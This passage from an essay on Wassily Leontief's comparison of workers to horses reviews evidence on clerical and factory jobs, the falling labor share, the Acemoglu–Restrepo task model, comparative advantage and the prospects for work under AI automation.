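A general decline in clerical work came only after 2000. The BLS's survey of employers counted about 23 million office and administrative support jobs in 2000 and about 18.5 million in 2023, although total employment had grown. Their share of all jobs fell from nearly 18 percent to about 12 percent. This survey and its job classification differ from those used in the table above, so the figures do not continue that series, but the fall is much too large to be explained by a change in definitions. Hunt and Hunt had called an absolute decline "extremely unlikely"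 in the foreseeable future, which held for the decade they were considering and for some years after it. Leontief and Duchin correctly forecast a decline but expected it at least a decade too early. Computers are not the only likely cause, since firms also moved office work abroad and cut staff in the recession of 2008 and 2009.

Factory workers also seem to have coped better than pessimists expected. Case Western Reserve University's *When computers took over the factory floor* describes a later study that measured which industries and regions computers affected most, then followed jobs and workers there over the long term. The most affected areas were in Michigan, Illinois, Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New York. Clingingsmith, an economist on the team, said the researchers were surprised by how well workers adapted.

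### Unemployment, hours and inequality since the essays

Leontief's essays are harder to test, because he set no date for the decline of labor. But in 1982 he also claimed that US unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next. He had mistaken the rise during the 1970s and the deep recession that followed for a lasting trend. Conversable Economist found in 2016 that the pattern had not continued, and that the rate had been at or below 5.5 percent during several later periods, including the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

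Leontief was right that the work week had stopped shrinking. In manufacturing it was a little under 42 hours in the mid-1940s and still around 40 eight decades later. In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes had expected technology to bring a 15-hour week. Conversable Economist argues that hours stayed long because technology also produces new things to want. People content with the goods of 1982 could work much less, but few Americans would accept that year's medicine, housing or computers. On this account, the long work week is evidence against Leontief's view that the economy would run short of uses for labor. The evidence is not conclusive, because long hours may also reflect employers' bargaining power or the way health insurance and careers in the United States depend on full-time work.

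The essays were most accurate about income. Leontief had asked who would receive the gains from technology if the market paid less for labor. Conversable Economist acknowledges that incomes became more unequal and that opportunities for less skilled workers worsened. It attributes these changes partly to technology, and recommends taxes on high incomes, wage subsidies, and spending on schools and retraining. Leontief's income policy would have served a similar purpose. The two disagree about planning. Leontief wanted government, management and labor to manage the change together, while Conversable Economist doubts that established firms and unions would welcome the disruption that new technology requires.

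### The labor share

David Autor and Anna Salomons's *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018) tested a version of Leontief's question on 28 industries in 18 rich countries since 1970. They used growth in an industry's total productivity, meaning output relative to labor and capital together, as a stand-in for automation. They traced its effects beyond the industry where it began, as an input-output study does. Unlike Leontief and Duchin, they estimated from past data how employment and demand had responded.

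Industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs. Their customers hired more people because supplies were cheaper, and rising incomes raised demand throughout the economy. These gains more than made up for the losses, so automation did not reduce total employment. But it did reduce the labor share, because gains elsewhere did not offset the fall within the automating industries. This effect on the labor share was absent in the 1970s and grew stronger in later decades.

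This is close to what Leontief's essays predicted for income, but not to what they predicted for jobs. However, Autor and Salomons's measure, total productivity, also rises when a firm is better managed or redesigns a product, so their estimates cover more than machines replacing workers.

In the United States, most of the fall in the labor share came long after Leontief wrote. In the BLS's measure for businesses outside farming, workers received more than 60 percent of income for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Their share dropped to about 57 percent in the early 2010s and to about 54 percent by late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists disagree about how much of the fall automation caused. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of it to the growth of large, highly productive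 firms that spend a small part of their revenue on labor. Computers may have helped such firms grow, but Leontief described a different process, in which machines make workers less useful to every employer.

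## How the horse comparison is used in debates about AI and jobs

Writers on AI and jobs have mostly taken up the horse comparison from Leontief's essays and ignored the model he built with Duchin. In the Foreign Affairs article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the comparison against economists' standard argument that pessimists about automation commit the "lump of labor fallacy" by assuming that the amount of work is fixed, so that machines must leave less of it for people. They replied that an observer in the early 1900s could have accused pessimists about horses of the same fallacy, because the number of horses had kept growing despite the telegraph and the railroad, but would soon have been wrong.

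A New York Times column, *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), retold Leontief's points about oats and votes. It reported that most economists still rejected the comparison but that their consensus was "starting to fray". Autor and Salomons (2017) opened *Robocalypse Now*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, with Leontief's sentence about tractors. They found no threat to total employment in their data, but warned that no economic law guarantees that labor will always be scarce enough to earn a reasonable living. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the consensus hardened again as US unemployment fell in 2019 to its lowest level since the 1960s. In 2024 a World Economic Forum article listed the comparison among failed predictions.

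### A quotation with several dates

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, quoted Leontief as saying that labor would become less and less important and that he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job. They credited the words to his 1952 essay "Machines and Man". In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) credited the same words to an interview in Charlotte Curtis's New York Times column of February 8, 1983, and introduced them as part of an analogy with horses. If Leontief made the horse comparison in that interview, he did so almost three months before his newsletter piece of April 1983.

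The 1952 date still appears despite the correction. In *More than programming?*, Walsh (2023) writes that Leontief used horses as an example in 1952, in a work on how the working week and the distribution of income could adapt to technology. That description fits the 1982 essay much better. Scientific American's summary of the 1952 essay does not mention horses, and neither Walsh nor Acemoglu and Restrepo quote a line about horses from it. The evidence for the 1966 date is no stronger.

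The wrong dates make Leontief look like a worse forecaster than he was. Three decades of job growth would count against a prediction made in 1952, but Leontief made his in 1983, when he already knew about that growth.

### Partial substitutes and a general one

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* makes the best recent case for the comparison, drawing on what happened to horses before the tractor. It begins with English canals, where a horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo in a boat as in a cart. Some observers expected canals to put many horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and total demand for horses held up.

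Railroads were a more direct threat to horses. Early in 1830, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But railroads also created work for horses, which carried passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Vehicles with internal combustion engines eventually took over both the short trips and the farm work, which left horses with no other work to move to.

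According to the horse comparison, two centuries of job growth alongside automation are weak evidence about AI. Every earlier machine replaced people in some tasks and left them others, and in 1900 horses had an equally good record of growing employment alongside machines. The argument is sound, because the same economics explains both the growth in horse numbers and the collapse, but it does not establish that AI will become a general substitute for people, or when.

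The horse comparison casts doubt on lists of things that machines cannot do, because those limits protect workers only until someone overcomes them. A tractor sales booklet of 1915 told farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. Leontief made the same kind of claim when he exempted creative imagination, as did Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose list of human strengths included dexterity, common sense and coming up with useful new ideas. They thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labor in the decade ending in 2025, but did not rule it out later.

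In *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, uses horses to argue that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. Jones says that engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries and had no effect on horses for most of that time, but that horses then disappeared within twenty years. Chess computers similarly gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, yet went from nearly always losing to grandmasters to nearly always beating them in about ten years.

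The Elo formula shows how steady progress can produce a sudden reversal. A player who leads by *d* points can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, which is 90 percent with a lead of 382 points and 10 percent with a deficit of 382. A computer that gains 50 points a year needs about 15 years to go from 10 percent to 90 percent, somewhat longer than Jones says but still short compared with forty years of improvement. Jones also exaggerates the speed of the horses' decline when he says that 90 percent of them disappeared between 1930 and 1950. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the population in 1950 was 70 percent below its peak of some three decades earlier and was still falling in 1960.

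Jones's last example comes from personal experience. In 2024, Jones and other longtime employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. Claude began answering some of them that December, and six months later Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, at a thousandth of the cost by Jones's estimate. Demand for answers had grown while demand for human answers shrank, just as demand for horses fell while demand for transport grew. However, this is one person's account of one task at an AI company, and Jones still had the rest of the job to do.

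### New tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief by arguing that people, unlike horses, have an advantage over machines in new and more complex tasks. They built a model to find out when that advantage is enough to keep people employed.

In the model, an economy produces output by completing tasks, arranged from the simplest to the most complex. The tasks range from *N* − 1 to *N*, so the length of the range is always 1. Capital can perform any task up to a point *I*, and only people can perform those above it. Automation raises *I*. Inventing new tasks raises *N*, and each new task replaces the simplest old one.

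Suppose *N* is 10 and *I* is 9.4. If firms automate everything they can, machines do the tasks from 9 to 9.4 and people do the remaining 60 percent. Further automation that raises *I* to 9.6 cuts the human share to 40 percent. If inventors then create enough new tasks to raise *N* to 10.2, the range runs from 9.2 to 10.2, and people again do 60 percent of the tasks.

With a fixed stock of capital, automation always reduces employment and the labor share in this model, and it may reduce wages too. New tasks have the opposite effects. When capital can grow, the productivity gains from automation eventually raise wages, but employment and the labor share still end up lower than without automation.

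In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms choose whether to invent ways to automate work or new tasks for people. Automation makes labor cheaper relative to what it produces, so further automation becomes less profitable to invent and new tasks become more so. A burst of automation can therefore correct itself. Employment and the labor share return to their old levels if the burst was a run of lucky inventions, but settle at lower levels if automation has become permanently easier to invent. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms have too little reason to create new tasks and eventually automate everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare that outcome to Leontief's "horse equilibrium".

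Their model thus gives conditions under which Leontief would be right, rather than showing him to be wrong. Its conclusions also depend heavily on the assumption that every new task starts out as human work. Autor and Salomons describe a rival model by the economist Daniel Susskind in which cheaper labor does not prompt anyone to create new tasks, and workers inevitably become poorer as machines advance. If AI could learn a new task as soon as somebody thought of it, raising *N* would not help workers much.

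The evidence that new tasks have mattered comes from job titles. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that an occupation whose share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher in 1980 grew about 0.4 percent a year faster until 2015. They calculated that the extra growth in such occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the 50 million or so jobs the United States added. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) reports more loosely that about half of the growth was in occupations where titles or tasks changed. These are correlations, and a fast-growing occupation may acquire specialized titles because it is growing. New tasks also do not always prevent an occupation from shrinking. Acemoglu and Restrepo include the more specialized work of administrative assistants among their examples, but the number of secretaries fell.

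Studies of industrial robots show that new work does not always appear where machines replace workers. Walsh reports that a 2017 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1993 and 2007 each additional robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.5 percent. Autor and Salomons summarize a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries in 17 European Union countries and found that robots raised wages and had no measurable effect on total hours worked. The American study compared places with more and fewer robots, so it could detect local harm that an average across industries might hide. Most robots did a narrow set of jobs in heavy industry, so both studies measured the effects of machines that could only partly substitute for human labor.

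Acemoglu and Restrepo also give a reason to expect too much automation. An employer who replaces a worker saves the whole wage, but society gains only what the worker could produce elsewhere, which is less than the wage if the wage is above the market-clearing level or other jobs are hard to find. Some machines are therefore profitable for the firm even though the economy would be better off without them.

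### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Some economists think that lasting technological unemployment is nearly impossible because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, people should do whatever they are least bad at, which frees the machines for the work where their lead is greatest. Joel Mokyr and two other economic historians made this argument in 2015.

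*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests the idea of comparative advantage on a farm with one horse, one tractor and three acres to plow each day. In a day, the horse can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and the tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre the horse plows means 5 ton-miles less hauling, while each acre the tractor plows means 10 less, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing.

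| | Acres plowed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor, with the horse plowing one acre | 3 | 30 |

The horse's work is worth 10 ton-miles of hauling a day. If its feed, stabling and care cost more than that, the farmer is better off getting rid of it. Comparative advantage determines which work the horse should do, but that work may not cover the cost of keeping it. The equivalent danger for people is a wage below subsistence.

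A good reply is that tractors made feed cheaper, and AI might likewise make food, housing and medicine cheaper, so that a lower wage would still support a worker. When one of the essay's readers raised this point, its author conceded that it weakened the analogy, since AGI (AI that matches people in all areas) could lower costs more broadly than tractors did. The author then suggested that the real problem might be equipment, because most people need tools, buildings or vehicles to work productively, and investors may prefer to spend the money on machines that run without workers.

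The author sketched this in a formula. Let output be

*A*ₕ × *L*^(2/3) × *K*ₕ^(1/3) + *A*ᵣ × *K*ᵣ,

where *L* is labor, *K*ₕ is the capital that people work with, *K*ᵣ is the capital in robots, and *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how productive each method is. Investors move capital until it earns the same return in both. Wages then hold steady only if *A*ₕ grows at least a third as fast as *A*ᵣ. If robots improve by 10 percent a year and the technology that helps people improves by 2 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in roughly 35 years. The robots in this formula never need a human being, which is why the result is so bleak.

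*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a case in which people and artificial labor contribute to the same output and share the same physical capital. Let β measure how far automation has gone, with 1 meaning that no task needs people, and let Λ be the amount of artificial labor. Near full automation, and with a constant workforce of constant productivity, the total income of workers moves in proportion to

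(1 − β) × *K*^α × Λ^(1 − α − ρ),

where *K* is physical capital, α is the share of income that goes to it, and ρ measures how easily artificial labor substitutes for human labor, with 1 meaning perfectly.

The first term shrinks as automation spreads, but the others can grow. If α is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in both physical capital and artificial labor raises output about tenfold, and the last two terms multiply workers' income by about 3.2. The part of production that needs people could then shrink by two-thirds before their total income fell, but by then the labor share would be only about a tenth of what it had been. If ρ is instead above 0.7, additional artificial labor by itself reduces workers' income.

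Whether wages can hold up near full automation depends on whether production still needs something from people that machines cannot easily replace. If it does, wages could keep up with the cost of living, but labor's share of income would still fall, as Leontief expected.

### Customers, owners and voters

People also differ from horses because they buy things, so a larger population means more customers as well as more workers. Autor and Salomons found that employment in 19 countries had risen almost in step with population over more than three decades, and that productivity growth had changed employment by only a few percentage points. But demand creates jobs for people only if people are needed to meet it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but did not keep horses in work.

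Walsh, an AI researcher, distinguishes "closed" jobs, where the amount of work is fixed, from "open" ones. There are only so many windows to clean or insurance claims to process, while chemists who work faster can do more chemistry. The distinction helps predict the effect of a tool that assists chemists, but it is less helpful if a machine can do the additional chemistry on its own.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on work that customers want a person to do. People go to plays and sports events to see human ability, and they pay teachers, therapists and bartenders in large part for human contact. This demand does not depend on machines being bad at anything, so better machines would not necessarily remove it. Horses also kept some work of this kind, in racing and pony rides, but it employed far fewer of them than farms and streets had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubt that such work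 will be enough in the long run.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's other objections concern income. Unlike horses, people can own machines, but ownership is very unequal. They cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth, and an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. They suggest a "robot dividend" modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly sum. The 2014 payment was $1,884, which is useful but far too little to live on.

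Alaskans approved the state's Permanent Fund by two to one, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect voters elsewhere to protect themselves too, or to revolt if governments ignore them. They list voting among the differences between people and horses that Leontief missed, although he had made the point himself. Ownership and votes can determine who receives the income from machines, but neither gives an employer a reason to hire anyone, so these objections do not refute Leontief's claim about labor.

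Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people, as Leontief had proposed. Walsh notes that the average American work week has fallen from about 60 hours to 33 since the industrial revolution, and that Germans average 26 hours once holidays are counted. But the American factory week has hardly changed since the 1940s. Walsh also cites an estimate that machines could soon take over a quarter of what lawyers do. If demand for legal work did not grow, firms could dismiss a quarter of their lawyers or cut every lawyer's week from 40 hours to 30. The lawyers on shorter weeks would lose a quarter of their pay if their hourly rate stayed the same, which is why Leontief paired shorter hours with an income policy.
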